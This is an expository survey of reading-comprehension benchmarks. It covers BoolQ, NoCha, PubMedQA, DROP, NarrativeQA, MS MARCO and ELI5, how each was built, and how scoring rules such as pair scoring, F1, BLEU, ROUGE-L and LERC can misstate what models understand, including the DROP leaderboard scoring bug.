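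For BoolQ, one annotator wrote 339 edited questions in 70 sets and another checked them, which took about 16 hours in all. According to one passage, the athlete Deion Sanders took part in the 1992 World Series. The edit changes the question from whether he ever won a World Series to whether he ever played in one, and the answer changes from no to yes. According to another passage, the White House has been the home of every president since John Adams. "Does the president live in the White House?" becomes "Did George Washington live in the White House?", and the answer changes from yes to no.

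RoBERTa scored 86.1% on the ordinary test questions and 71.1% on the edited ones. It answered every question correctly, including the original, in 59.0% of the sets. Its errors were concentrated in certain sets, as one would expect if it sometimes gave the same answer however the question changed. If the errors had been scattered at random, only about one set in six would have been fully correct, because a set has nearly five edited questions on average.

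Some of the 15-point drop may have other causes. Gardner and colleagues didn't test people on the edited BoolQ items, but human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited items of four other datasets. One of the three BoolQ examples they print also seems to have the wrong answer. The passage is about the film *The Fate of the Furious* and mentions plans for a ninth and a tenth film. The edited question is whether this film is "the first of multiple movies", and the gold answer is yes, although the film is evidently the eighth. They also warn that contrast sets can expose a failure but can't confirm that a model understands, because no one can write every possible edit.

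### True and false claims about the same novel

NoCha, introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), tests reading of whole novels. People who had read recent novels wrote pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. The dataset has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, which average about 98,500 words. Of these books, 63 were published in 2023 or 2024, so the stories are unlikely to be in models' training data.

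A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it earns credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. One pair is about a murder mystery whose narrator hints early at how the first victim will die. A model found these hints when judging the true claim, but found none when judging the false claim, which denies that any hints come before chapter 11. It therefore earns no credit for the pair, although it would earn half under ordinary accuracy.

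Two fair coin tosses are both right a quarter of the time, so the chance level falls from 50% to 25%. Suppose, more generally, that a model ignores the book and answers "true" with probability t. It is then right about the true claim with probability t and about the false claim with probability 1 − t:

accuracy on single claims = (t + (1 − t)) ÷ 2 = 50%

accuracy on pairs = t × (1 − t)

The first figure doesn't depend on t. The second is 25% for a fair coin, 16% for a model that says "true" 80% of the time, and 0% for a model that always says "true". A preference for either answer therefore lowers the pair score, whereas a preference for "yes" raises the BoolQ score.

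| Model | True claims correct | False claims correct | All claims correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 59.7% | 83.7% | 71.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 69.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 68.0% | 40.2% |
| Command R, short prompt | 74.4% | 44.3% | 59.3% | 22.5% |

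The models did not all judge the same pairs, because some books were too long for some of them and the Gemini models refused others. The commercial models ranked in the same order on the 354 pairs that all of them judged.

GPT-4o got both claims right in 344 of 617 pairs and both wrong in only 15. In the other 258, about two in five, it got only one claim right because it gave the same verdict on two claims that contradict each other. Its 76.7% accuracy on single claims does not show this inconsistency.

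Pair scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. Karpinska and colleagues report that no model with downloadable weights beat chance, and Command R scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It usually gave the two similar claims in a pair the same verdict, but when its verdicts differed, both were right in 100 pairs and both wrong in only 17. Random guessing would have produced about as many fully wrong pairs as fully correct ones, so Command R's verdicts reflected some information from the books.

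Other people who had read the same novels agreed with 97.4% of the labels in a sample of 152 claims. If their disagreements were randomly distributed, they would get about 95% of pairs right. The best model was therefore far behind people, especially on claims that depend on the whole book. The commercial models got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to check the claims, but 41.6% when checking them required the whole story.

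A model can reach a correct verdict despite misreading the text. GPT-4o correctly rejected the false claim about the murder mystery, but it cited a bloodied handprint and a dripping weapon from the prologue as evidence, even though the victim was poisoned. Three of the researchers checked explanations for books they had read and found errors in 22% of GPT-4o's explanations for correct verdicts and 66% of Gemini Flash 1.5's.

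Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that the leading score on NoCha by early 2025 was 67.4%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. They also trained small models on claims a language model had written from chapter outlines. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha, whose human writers used details an outline would leave out. These scores are too old to show how well current models read novels. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of NoCha private, to respect copyright and to keep it out of training data, so other researchers can't simply run it on each new model.

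More recent tests apply pair scoring to other material. *SciClaimEval* (2026) keeps a scientific claim the same but alters the evidence, such as a figure, so that it no longer supports the claim. Every model scored lower on pairs than on items scored separately. In *SciTrue* (2026), a combination of the three strongest models got 72.2% of these pairs right. An early run appeared to reach 99.4%, but its software had used a hidden field that identified which items were paired. A system with that information can always give the two items different answers, which raises the chance of guessing both correctly from 25% to 50%.

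Pairing questions guards against a model that always gives the same answer only if the two questions in each pair have different correct answers. In *Hob-VL* (2026), a set of yes/no questions about images, always giving the same answer gets half of the pairs right, so the two questions in many pairs must have the same correct answer. One model said "yes" to 98.6% of the questions in ordinary language. It gave conflicting answers to only 1.7% of the pairs, but its accuracy was 50.4%.

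### "Maybe" and "cannot be answered"

With only two labels, a model has to choose one even when it lacks evidence. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o five short excerpts from each novel instead of the full text, it correctly labeled 90.0% of the false claims but only 33.7% of the true ones, presumably because it labeled anything it couldn't find in the excerpts as false. A third label lets a model indicate that the text doesn't settle the question, as "unanswerable" does in SQuAD 2.0.

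The third label in *PubMedQA*, "maybe", has a different meaning. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) used medical papers whose titles are questions. The passage is the paper's abstract without its conclusion, and the answer sums up that conclusion. One question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to the abstract, it occurred in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who didn't, a statistically significant difference, so the answer is yes.

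"Maybe" applies when the answer is yes under some conditions and no under others, or when a question covers several treatments and only some work. Jin and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the answer to most research questions is "maybe", since hardly any treatment helps everyone. Their annotators therefore answered "yes" if the paper's results supported that answer. A model has to learn this convention as well as understand the abstract.

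Of the 1,000 questions annotators labelled, 55.2% have the answer "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". Since a model could never answer "maybe" and still lose little accuracy, Jin and colleagues also report macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the three labels' F1 scores, calculated over questions instead of words. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.552 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The other two labels get 0, so the macro-F1 is 0.71 ÷ 3 = 0.24.

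| PubMedQA test set | Accuracy | Rescaled accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 55.2% | 0 | 23.7 |
| BioBERT, best version | 68.1% | 0.29 | 52.7 |
| One annotator, without the conclusion | 78.0% | 0.51 | 72.2 |
| One annotator, with the conclusion | 90.4% | 0.79 | 84.2 |

BioBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on medical papers, scored 10 points below the annotator on accuracy but almost 20 points below on macro-F1, which suggests that it was weakest on the rarer labels. The human scores may be somewhat inflated, because the same two annotators decided the gold answers together.

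PubMedQA also includes 211,300 training questions that a program generated from titles written as statements, and 92.8% of their answers are "yes". BioBERT scored 96.5% on a held-out portion of these questions. Its rescaled score is 0.52, only slightly above BERT's 0.48 on BoolQ, although their raw accuracies differ by 16 points.

PubMedQA's leaderboard still uses the 500-question test set, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). Some researchers now use the questions without the abstracts. In *SEMA-RAG* (2026), the system has to find its own evidence, so a wrong answer may come from a failed search rather than poor reading. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) adds a third answer to BoolQ by allowing models to reply "I don't know". Every BoolQ question has a gold answer of yes or no, so ordinary accuracy always counts this reply as wrong, and a model that guesses when unsure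 will outscore an otherwise identical one that gives this reply.

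## Numerical answers: DROP and its removal from a public leaderboard

Random guessing answers half of a balanced set of yes/no questions correctly but seldom produces the right number. Numbers also vary less in wording than phrases, so a program should be able to grade them reliably. Dua and colleagues built DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) largely around numerical answers. By 2019 models had matched people on SQuAD, and the researchers wanted questions that a model couldn't answer by finding a single phrase. DROP's questions require operations such as adding, counting and sorting.

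### Building the dataset

1. The researchers searched Wikipedia for passages that tell a series of events and contain many numbers. Reports on American football games and history articles suited them best, and they added other passages with at least twenty numbers. This gave about 7,000 passages.
2. Each crowdworker received five passages and had to write at least 12 questions about them, after seeing examples that involved addition or subtraction, finding a minimum or maximum, counting, selection and comparison.
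3. BiDAF, one of the span models that Jia and Liang had fooled with added sentences in 2017, tried each question as the worker wrote it. Workers could submit only questions that it got wrong.
4. The worker answered with a date, a number or one or more spans, which could come from the passage or from the question itself. Since questions with numerical answers had to name the unit, the gold answer could be a bare figure.
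5. For the development and test sets, at least two other workers answered each question or marked it as invalid. The researchers dropped the 0.7% that were invalid.

DROP contains 96,567 questions. At $5 for 12 questions, each one cost about 42 cents to write, compared with as little as 12 cents for SQuAD. In a sample of 350 questions, subtraction was the most common operation, at 28.8%, and answering a question required information from an average of 2.2 separate places in the passage.

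Dua and colleagues measured how well the workers agreed with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.81 for numbers, 0.65 for dates and 0.62 for spans. The figure for dates is the least certain, because only about 1.5% of the answers are dates. Workers can disagree about the facts as well as about where a span begins and ends. For a question about who scored the first touchdown of a game, Dua and colleagues stored both Chaz Schilens and JaMarcus Russell, the quarterback who threw the pass, as gold answers. The evaluation counts either name as correct.

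### Answers that no span contains

One DROP passage, which *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* uses as an example, describes a census. It gives 218,590 people and 79,667 households, and it lists the shares of German (22.5%), Irish (13.1%) and Italian (9.8%) people. One question is how many more people there are than households. A reader has to find the two totals among the other figures, see that "how many more" calls for a difference, and subtract:

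218,590 − 79,667 = 138,923

The passage doesn't contain 138,923, so a model that can only copy from it cannot answer. Likewise, the answers to 45% of the training questions were not spans of the passage. Most of these answers are results of a calculation or a count. Others are lists of separate phrases, or words that occur only in the question.

Some questions also need knowledge from outside the passage. In an example from *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (2026), the Lions open the scoring with a 23-yard field goal and the Buccaneers tie the game with a 38-yard one. The question is how many points the Buccaneers needed to tie. The answer is 3, because every field goal is worth three points.

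About 62% of the answers in the development set are numbers, and 45% of all answers do not appear in the passage, so at least 17% of the questions have a numerical answer that does appear there. Many of these still require reasoning. One asks how many yards the longest scoring play of the first quarter covered. The answer, 49, is in the game report, but a reader has to compare it with an 11-yard run and ignore an 85-yard return in the second quarter. In other cases the match is a coincidence, as when the answer is a count of two and the passage mentions a 2-yard run.

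Span models did much worse on DROP than on SQuAD. BERT's exact match (EM) was 84.7% on SQuAD 1.1 and 29.5% on DROP. The researchers scored 94.1% on 560 DROP test questions. The answer format accounts for much of the difference between BERT's scores. If 45% of the test questions also lack a span answer, BERT could score at most 55%, so it correctly answered slightly more than half of the questions it could answer. Those questions were probably also harder than SQuAD's, since the workers had kept only questions that BiDAF got wrong.

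### NAQANet's four output layers

Dua and colleagues then extended a span model called QANet so that it could produce answers the passage doesn't contain. The new model, NAQANet, has four output layers, each for a different way of answering:

| Output layer | What it predicts | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage span | A start and an end in the passage | How many yards was the longest scoring play of the first quarter? | 49 |
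| Question span | A start and an end in the question | Which group from the census is larger: German or Irish? | German |
| Count | One of the ten numbers from 0 to 9 | How many ethnicities had less than 10000 people? | 3 |
| Signed sum | A plus, a minus or a zero for every number in the passage | How many more people are there than households? | 138,923 |

The count layer doesn't go through the passage and tally items. It chooses among ten categories, much as a model for multiple choice does, and it can never answer 10 or more. In the signed sum, each number nᵢ in the passage gets a sign sᵢ, which is +1, −1 or 0:

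answer = s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … + sₖnₖ

For the census question, 218,590 should get +1, 79,667 should get −1, and every other number, including the year of the census, should get 0. The network only chooses the signs, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Choosing the signs is still hard, because a passage with twenty numbers allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

A classifier decides which layer to use. It takes two lists of numbers that summarize the passage and the question, h_P and h_Q, and a small network (FFN) turns them into four probabilities that add up to 1:

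p(type) = softmax(FFN([h_P, h_Q]))

NAQANet selects the most probable answer type, then the best answer of that type. If it selects the wrong type, the answer is usually wrong too. For example, if the classifier selects "count" for the census question, the model can only output a number from 0 to 9, however well its other layers process the passage.

DROP stores each answer but not the method for reaching it, so the training program had to search for methods. It looked for every matching span, the matching count, and every sum or difference of two numbers that gave the gold answer. Training then raised the combined probability of all of them. Some of these methods give the right answer only by coincidence. If the gold answer is 3, the program accepts a count of three objects, a "3" anywhere in the passage, and 10 − 7, even if the 10 and the 7 have nothing to do with the question.

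Dua and colleagues measured how common such accidents were in semantic parsers, which translate a question into a formal query and run it on a table extracted from the passage. In a sample of 60 questions, only 8 had a query that both gave the gold answer and matched the question's meaning. The parsers scored at most 11.5 F1. A model trained on accidental matches can learn methods that fail on new questions, and the gold answers alone don't show this.

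On the test set, QANet had an F1 of 28.4. Adding the count layer raised it to 32.8, and adding signed sums instead raised it to 43.0. The complete NAQANet reached 47.0, compared with 96.4 for people. In one passage, the 15-year-long Great Turkish War starts in 1683. Asked when the war ended, NAQANet answered 1668 instead of 1698. It seems to have found the right two numbers but given the 15 a minus sign.

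Its layers also left some questions out of reach. "How many percent were not German?" has the answer 77.5, but the signed sum can't produce it unless the number 100 is in the passage. The Multi-Type Multi-Span Network added a layer that subtracts a number from 100 and extended the search for training routes to sums of three numbers. The share of training questions with at least one route to the gold answer grew as follows:

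| Routes included | Training questions covered |
|---|---|
| Spans of the passage or question | 56.4% |
| Sums and differences as well | 91.7% |
| Counts as well | 94.4% |
| Subtraction from 100 as well | 97.9% |

These figures include accidental routes, which become more common as the search allows more combinations. But the network's test F1 of 79.9 shows that it learned many useful ones. On the development set, replacing NAQANet's QANet encoder with BERT, while keeping similar output layers, raised F1 from 49.2 to 67.4, and the new network's other changes raised it to 80.5.

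### DROP's scoring rules and baselines

DROP reports EM and a stricter version of F1 that is 0 whenever the numbers differ. For answers with several spans, the scorer pairs each span in the reply with the gold span it overlaps most, regardless of order and using each only once, then averages F1 over the pairs. One question asks which players scored ten or more touchdowns. The gold answer is Craig and Montana, and the Multi-Type Multi-Span Network returned "Craig" and "Rice". The first pair scores 1 and the second 0, so the F1 is 0.5 and the EM is 0. The scoring program for TAT-QA, a later dataset of questions about financial reports, also pairs spans. But this program, *tatqa metric*, switches off the number check when pairing, so a span with a wrong number can still get credit for its other words.

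The DROP scorer also converts numbers to a common form before comparing them, so "10" and "10.0" both become "10.0". It recognizes a string as a number only if the programming language can read it as a number, which excludes "One". *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) discusses a DROP question to which "One" is a correct answer. The question is how many scoring drives took place in the first half, and the gold answer is "1".

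To look for shortcuts, Dua and colleagues trained QANet with either the passage or the question blanked out. It scored an F1 of 8.6 with only the question and 2.3 with only the passage. A third baseline, which gave the most common answers for the question's first word, scored 1.4. The question-only model probably got much of its score from questions such as "German or Irish?", which contain both possible answers.

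These low scores are weaker evidence than they look. The two QANet versions could only copy, so they couldn't guess that a team kicked two field goals unless a "2" appeared in the text they could copy from. A uniform guess from 0 to 9 would be right on a tenth of the questions whose answer is a single-digit count, and a model that had learned which counts are common would do better. The third baseline returned the three most common answers together, and a list of three almost never exactly matches a single gold answer.

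### Why most models scored below 10

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The leaderboard runs a collection of tests maintained by the non-profit EleutherAI, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Three weeks later, the company investigated why most models, including ones that did well on the leaderboard's other tests, had an F1 below 10 out of 100 on DROP. It published its findings in *Open LLM Leaderboard*.

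The first fault was in the conversion of numbers. The prompt showed each model several passages with questions and answers, then a new passage and question. Many models gave an answer and then went on to write another passage in the same style. In one case the gold answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", two line breaks, and the start of an invented passage about a census. The table follows both through the clean-up, with ⏎ for a line break:

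| Step | Model's reply | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10⏎⏎Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360 | 10 |
| Split at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars | The first piece is "10⏎⏎Passage:", since a line break is not a separator | 10 |
| Remove punctuation | The first piece is "10⏎⏎Passage" | 10 |
| Convert numbers | The first piece stays as it is, because it isn't a number; 2011 becomes 2011.0 | 10.0 |
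| Remove articles and extra white space | 10 passage 2011.0 census recorded population of 1001360.0 | 10.0 |
| Compare words | "10" is not "10.0", so no word matches | F1 = 0 |

The last clean-up step separates "10" from "passage", but only after the number-conversion step has run, so a correct number followed by a line break could never match a gold number.

Even with the conversion repaired, so that the reply contained "10.0" in place of "10", its F1 would have been at most 0.22. Only one of its eight words would have matched the gold answer, giving a precision of 1/8.

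The extra words came from a second fault in the program, which stopped a model's output only at the first full stop. Hugging Face examined five models in detail with help from a team called Zeno and found that none of them got any decimal answers right, because the program cut off a reply of "12.25" after "12". It also found that good models that wrote long replies had lower F1 scores than weaker ones. The good models had followed the pattern of the prompt more closely, so after giving the answer they carried on with the next passage until they reached a full stop. Falcon-180B, one of the largest models on the leaderboard, was among those that scored lower than expected.

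As a test, Hugging Face cut the stored replies at the first line break and scored them again. The new DROP scores correlated with the models' results on other benchmarks, as the company had originally expected. The fix was only approximate because it couldn't restore missing digits after a decimal point.

A proper correction would have required rerunning the models on more than half of the examples. In 10% of cases, the gold answer was a decimal and the model had started it correctly before the program cut it off. Of the remaining replies, 40% ended in a number that might also have been incomplete. The full leaderboard update, which added DROP and two other tests, had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

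There was also no sound scoring program for DROP. EleutherAI's version very closely followed the official code, which was written when models returned only a short answer. Hugging Face withdrew DROP pending a new scoring program. The company still thought the questions were good, and nothing in the episode suggests otherwise. A user's forum post, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, lists the six tests in the second version of the leaderboard, and DROP is not among them.

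### DROP scores in 2025 and 2026

Other developers kept reporting DROP. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public set of tests with a table of results that the company updated until July 2025, gives F1 scores for a prompt with three worked examples:

| Model | DROP (F1) | MATH (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.2 | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.0 | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 82.1% |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 82.3 | 96.9% |
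| o3, default effort | 80.6 | 97.8% |
| o3, high effort | 89.8 | 98.1% |

The smallest GPT-4.1 model has the highest DROP score of the three, although it scores 20 points below the largest on MATH, a set of competition problems. It is unlikely to be the best at reading comprehension, and differences of two or three points at this level may reflect the wording of answers more than comprehension. OpenAI describes DROP as saturated for its newer models, meaning that it no longer separates them, and reports the scores only for completeness. The highest score in its table, 90.2 for o1, is still six points below the human F1.

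Errors in the dataset could account for that gap. Vendrow and colleagues took 250 DROP questions and inspected every one that at least one of several models had missed. They removed 41 as ambiguous or flawed and corrected the gold answers of 6 others. On the remaining 209, with all valid wordings accepted, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 4 errors (98% correct), and o1 made none at its highest reasoning setting. The same GPT-4o has an F1 of 79.8 in OpenAI's table. The two tests used different prompts and different selections of questions, but the scores are still far apart.

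Testing toolkits now use prompts that avoid the leaderboard's problem. EvalScope runs DROP with an instruction to think step by step and then write a final line that begins with "Answer:". A scorer can then ignore everything before that line, and a decimal point no longer ends the reply. EvalScope reports both EM and F1, with F1 as the main score. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same questions with prompts based on OpenAI's, but reports plain accuracy. DROP scores from the two toolkits are therefore not directly comparable.

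The official scorer is still strict about answers that aren't numbers. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) rewrote 12 answers that had received full marks, changing either the regional spelling or the order of day and month. EM fell from 100% to 33.3%, and F1 from 100 to 77.2. All of the lost F1 came from the six spelling changes, because F1 ignores word order. Twelve answers are too few for a precise estimate, and none was a number, but the rules that cause the losses apply to every span in the dataset.

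Researchers also use DROP to tune systems that call a language model several times. In *Fusion is the New Mutation* (2026), a search over such workflows raised the best score on DROP validation questions from 82.9% to 84.0%. The best workflow's first prompt lists question types, such as a calculation or a number to copy from the passage, and the model picks one so that later prompts can treat each type differently. NAQANet's classifier made a similar choice in 2019, but it had to learn the types from the answers alone.

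## Answers in the model's own words: NarrativeQA, MS MARCO and ELI5

Many of DROP's answers do not appear in the passage, but most are numbers, which a program can compare. A free-form answer can be any text, so a dataset can include questions about why two characters fought or how jellyfish manage without a brain, but someone then has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) reports that gold answers average 5 words in NarrativeQA, 14 in MS MARCO and 131 in ELI5.

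### Questions about whole books and films

Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, suspected that people who write questions while looking at a text mostly ask about single sentences. They therefore kept the full text from their question writers:

1. They collected 1,567 stories, half of them books from Project Gutenberg and half film scripts, and matched each with its plot summary on Wikipedia.
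2. Crowdworkers read only the summary and wrote ten questions with answers. They were to imagine a test for students who had read the whole story but not the summary. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying.
3. Crowdworkers then answered each question again from the summary, which gave it a second gold answer. They judged 2.3% of the questions unanswerable.

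A model can answer the resulting 46,765 questions from the summary, which averages about 650 tokens, or from the full story, which averages about 60,000. The same question can be much harder to answer from the full story. One question asks how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*, and the gold answer is "her son". The summary mentions that Dana "has had a son, Oscar". In the script, Dana puts the brakes on a baby buggy while a man named Frank makes faces at Oscar and compliments her on her good-looking kid. Another question asks which injury kills the hero of *Jacob's Ladder*. An attacker stabs him with a bayonet early in the script, but the doctors don't give up on him until the end.

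Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and many published scores come from the easier one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, uses only the summaries and picks one question at random for each.

### Questions from Bing users

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) uses questions that people typed into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The 2018 release has 1,010,916 of them, with typing errors and missing words left in. For each question, Bing supplied about ten passages from web pages. A paid editor marked the useful passages and wrote an answer from them, or recorded that the passages contained no answer.

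One user asked "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", a question about student aid in Ontario. According to one passage, applicants must be Canadian citizens, permanent residents or protected persons, and the editor has to work out what that means for a newcomer. Many other questions don't require this kind of inference. A classifier labelled 53% of the questions as asking for a description, 26% for a number, and 21% for a person, place or other entity.

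A separate editor later reviewed some of the answers and rewrote those that had poor grammar, made no sense without the question, or looked copied from a passage. For the search "tablespoon in cup", the answer "16" became "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." The 2018 release includes 182,669 rewritten answers.

### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Kočiský and colleagues score answers to NarrativeQA questions with the word-overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. MS MARCO's official evaluation program computes BLEU and ROUGE-L, according to *S-Net* (2017), which introduced a system for that dataset.

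BLEU measures how much of the reply also occurs in the gold answer. For each length n up to a limit N, let pₙ be the share of the reply's n-word sequences that the gold answer contains:

BLEU-N = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty lowers the score of a reply that is shorter than the gold answer. BLEU-1 counts only matching single words, while BLEU-4 also counts matching sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU-4 is a poor fit for NarrativeQA because a three-word reply has no four-word sequence to match.

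ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, then

precision = L ÷ words in the reply

recall = L ÷ words in the gold answer

and ROUGE-L combines the two as token F1 does, although some programs give recall more weight. The difference from token F1 is that shared words in the wrong order don't all count.

The gold answer to the question about *Jacob's Ladder* is "A bayonete stabbing to his gut", spelling mistake included. Three invented replies, each six words long like the gold answer, score as follows:

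| Reply | Words shared in order | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was bayoneted in the stomach | none | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A bullet wound to his gut | a, to, his, gut | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.67 | no |
| A bayonet stabbing to his gut | a, stabbing, to, his, gut | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.83 | yes |

The correct paraphrase scores zero, while the wrong answer gets two-thirds of the marks for "a", "to", "his" and "gut". The third reply loses a point because of its correct spelling. METEOR is less strict because it also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, but it would still give the bullet-wound answer credit for its four shared words.

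### How much of an answer a model can copy

In NarrativeQA, 44% of answers appear word for word in the summary and 30% in the full story, even though the annotation page blocked copying. One reason is that people often ask for things that have only one name. In a sample of 300 questions, 31% asked for a person and 10% for a place, compared with 9% for a reason.

Kočiský and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect copier would do. They let a program see the gold answer and pick the most similar span of the text. These are the ROUGE-L scores on the test set, multiplied by 100 as is usual for whole datasets:

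| Source of the answer | From the summary | From the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible span | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained span model | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Network that saw only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| A second person | 57.0 | not tested |

When NarrativeQA's questions are answered from summaries, the span that best matches the gold answers scores higher than a human answer. The comparison slightly favors the span, which was scored against two gold answers while the human answer was scored against one. Even so, a model could reach a human score on this version by copying alone, so the task is only partly abstractive. Copying works less well on the full stories, where the trained span model scored less than half as high as a network given no story text. Kočiský and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap in wording between the stories and the summaries, which were the source of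 the questions.

Answers in MS MARCO's first release were at least as easy to copy from the passages. Kočiský and colleagues observe that many are verbatim pieces of the passages, since the editors were free to copy. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) lists the dataset as extractive, alongside SQuAD. The paper's model, FastQA, mostly looks for a phrase of the right type near words from the question, and Kočiský and colleagues cite it as one of the copying models that did well on MS MARCO. In Bajaj and colleagues' first experiments, a program that ranked the passages and returned one whole had a ROUGE-L of 17.7, while a network that wrote its own answers from the passages scored 11.9.

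The rewritten answers are harder to copy from the passage, but they do not always require more understanding. In "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup", most of the added words come from the question, and the only fact is still the number from the passage. The span model BiDAF scored 26.8 on the original data and 17.0 on the rewritten answers. Bajaj and colleagues attribute the drop to answer words that do not appear in the passages. The new tasks also include questions without an answer, which BiDAF could not recognize, so the drop has at least two causes.

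The human scores for the 2018 release of MS MARCO are inflated. Five of the best editors answered 1,427 questions, and for each question the researchers kept the answer with the highest ROUGE-L against the gold answer, whereas a model gets only one attempt. The human scores were 73.7 on the task that accepts a bare reply such as "16" and 63.0 on the task with rewritten answers. Both tasks include questions without an answer.

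### Comparing the scores with human ratings

A word-overlap score could still be useful if correct answers usually shared more words with the gold answer than wrong ones did. Anthony Chen (not the Danqi Chen who studied the CNN questions), Stanovsky and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (2019). They took 500 model replies to NarrativeQA questions and 300 to questions from SemEval-2018 Task 11, a multiple-choice test about everyday activities that they made free-form by hiding the options and using the correct one as the gold answer. Two of the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how closely each reply captured the information in the gold answer. The researchers left out exact matches because any score would rate those correctly.

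They then compared the ratings with each score by rank correlation, which is 1 if the score puts the replies in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The overlap scores agreed least with people where the answers were most abstractive. ROUGE-L reached 0.71 on NarrativeQA but 0.57 on SemEval, where more of the answers share no words with the passage or question.

One NarrativeQA question asks who comes to pick up a package. The gold answer is "drug dealers", and the model answered "two men". The two men are drug dealers in the passage, so people gave the answer 5 out of 5, but its ROUGE-L score was 0. Without the passage, comparing the two phrases can't show that they match.

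The study also included 500 replies to ROPES, a span dataset about causes and effects, where token F1 had a rank correlation of 0.59. For one question the gold answer is "tip B", and the model's wrong reply, "tip A", received an F1 of 0.66. The clean-up step that removes articles probably deleted the "A", leaving "tip", with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

The same four researchers then collected enough ratings to train a scoring model. For *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers who could see the passage rated about 40,000 answers to questions from six datasets. Some answers came from question-answering models. Others were gold answers machine-translated into another language and back, which produced paraphrases that were often correct. The ratings cost about $6,000.

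The scoring model, LERC, is a version of BERT that predicts the human rating from the passage, the question, the gold answer and the reply. To see how it would do on a new dataset, the researchers trained it on five of the six datasets and tested it on the remaining one. They also wrote 200 pairs of similar replies, one better than the other, such as "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor", and counted how often each metric gave the better reply the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

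| Score | NarrativeQA, 2019 ratings | SemEval, 2019 ratings | NarrativeQA, MOCHA | All six datasets, MOCHA | Better reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 53.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 54.0% |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| LERC | – | – | 0.74 | 0.75 | 80.3% |

The rank correlations in the 2019 columns aren't directly comparable with the Pearson correlations in the MOCHA columns, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The paraphrases may also have made MOCHA harder for ROUGE-L. In the last column, the ROUGE-L and METEOR figures are averages recalculated from the results for the four datasets in that test, because the averages printed in *MOCHA* don't match those results.

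LERC follows human ratings much better than word overlap does, but it made little use of the passage. Without its preliminary training on multiple-choice questions, it did slightly better when given only the gold answer and the reply (0.74 on the development set) than when also given the passage and question (0.73). It also makes mistakes that word overlap doesn't. When asked at what age a character had a bounty on his head, a model answered 19 instead of 18. BLEU-1 scored this reply 0, but LERC scored it 5 out of 5, presumably because the numbers are similar.

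### ELI5 and the irrelevant documents

ELI5's answers are a paragraph or longer. Fan and colleagues took 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and used the answer with the most votes on each as the gold answer. For each question, they also searched a large archive of web pages and joined the most relevant extracts into a document of about 850 words.

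The Reddit users who wrote ELI5's answers never saw the document paired with each question, so they can't have copied from it. ELI5 is therefore the most abstractive of the three datasets, but its answers also have the weakest connection to any passage. In a sample of 500 questions, the document contained the full answer to only 65%.

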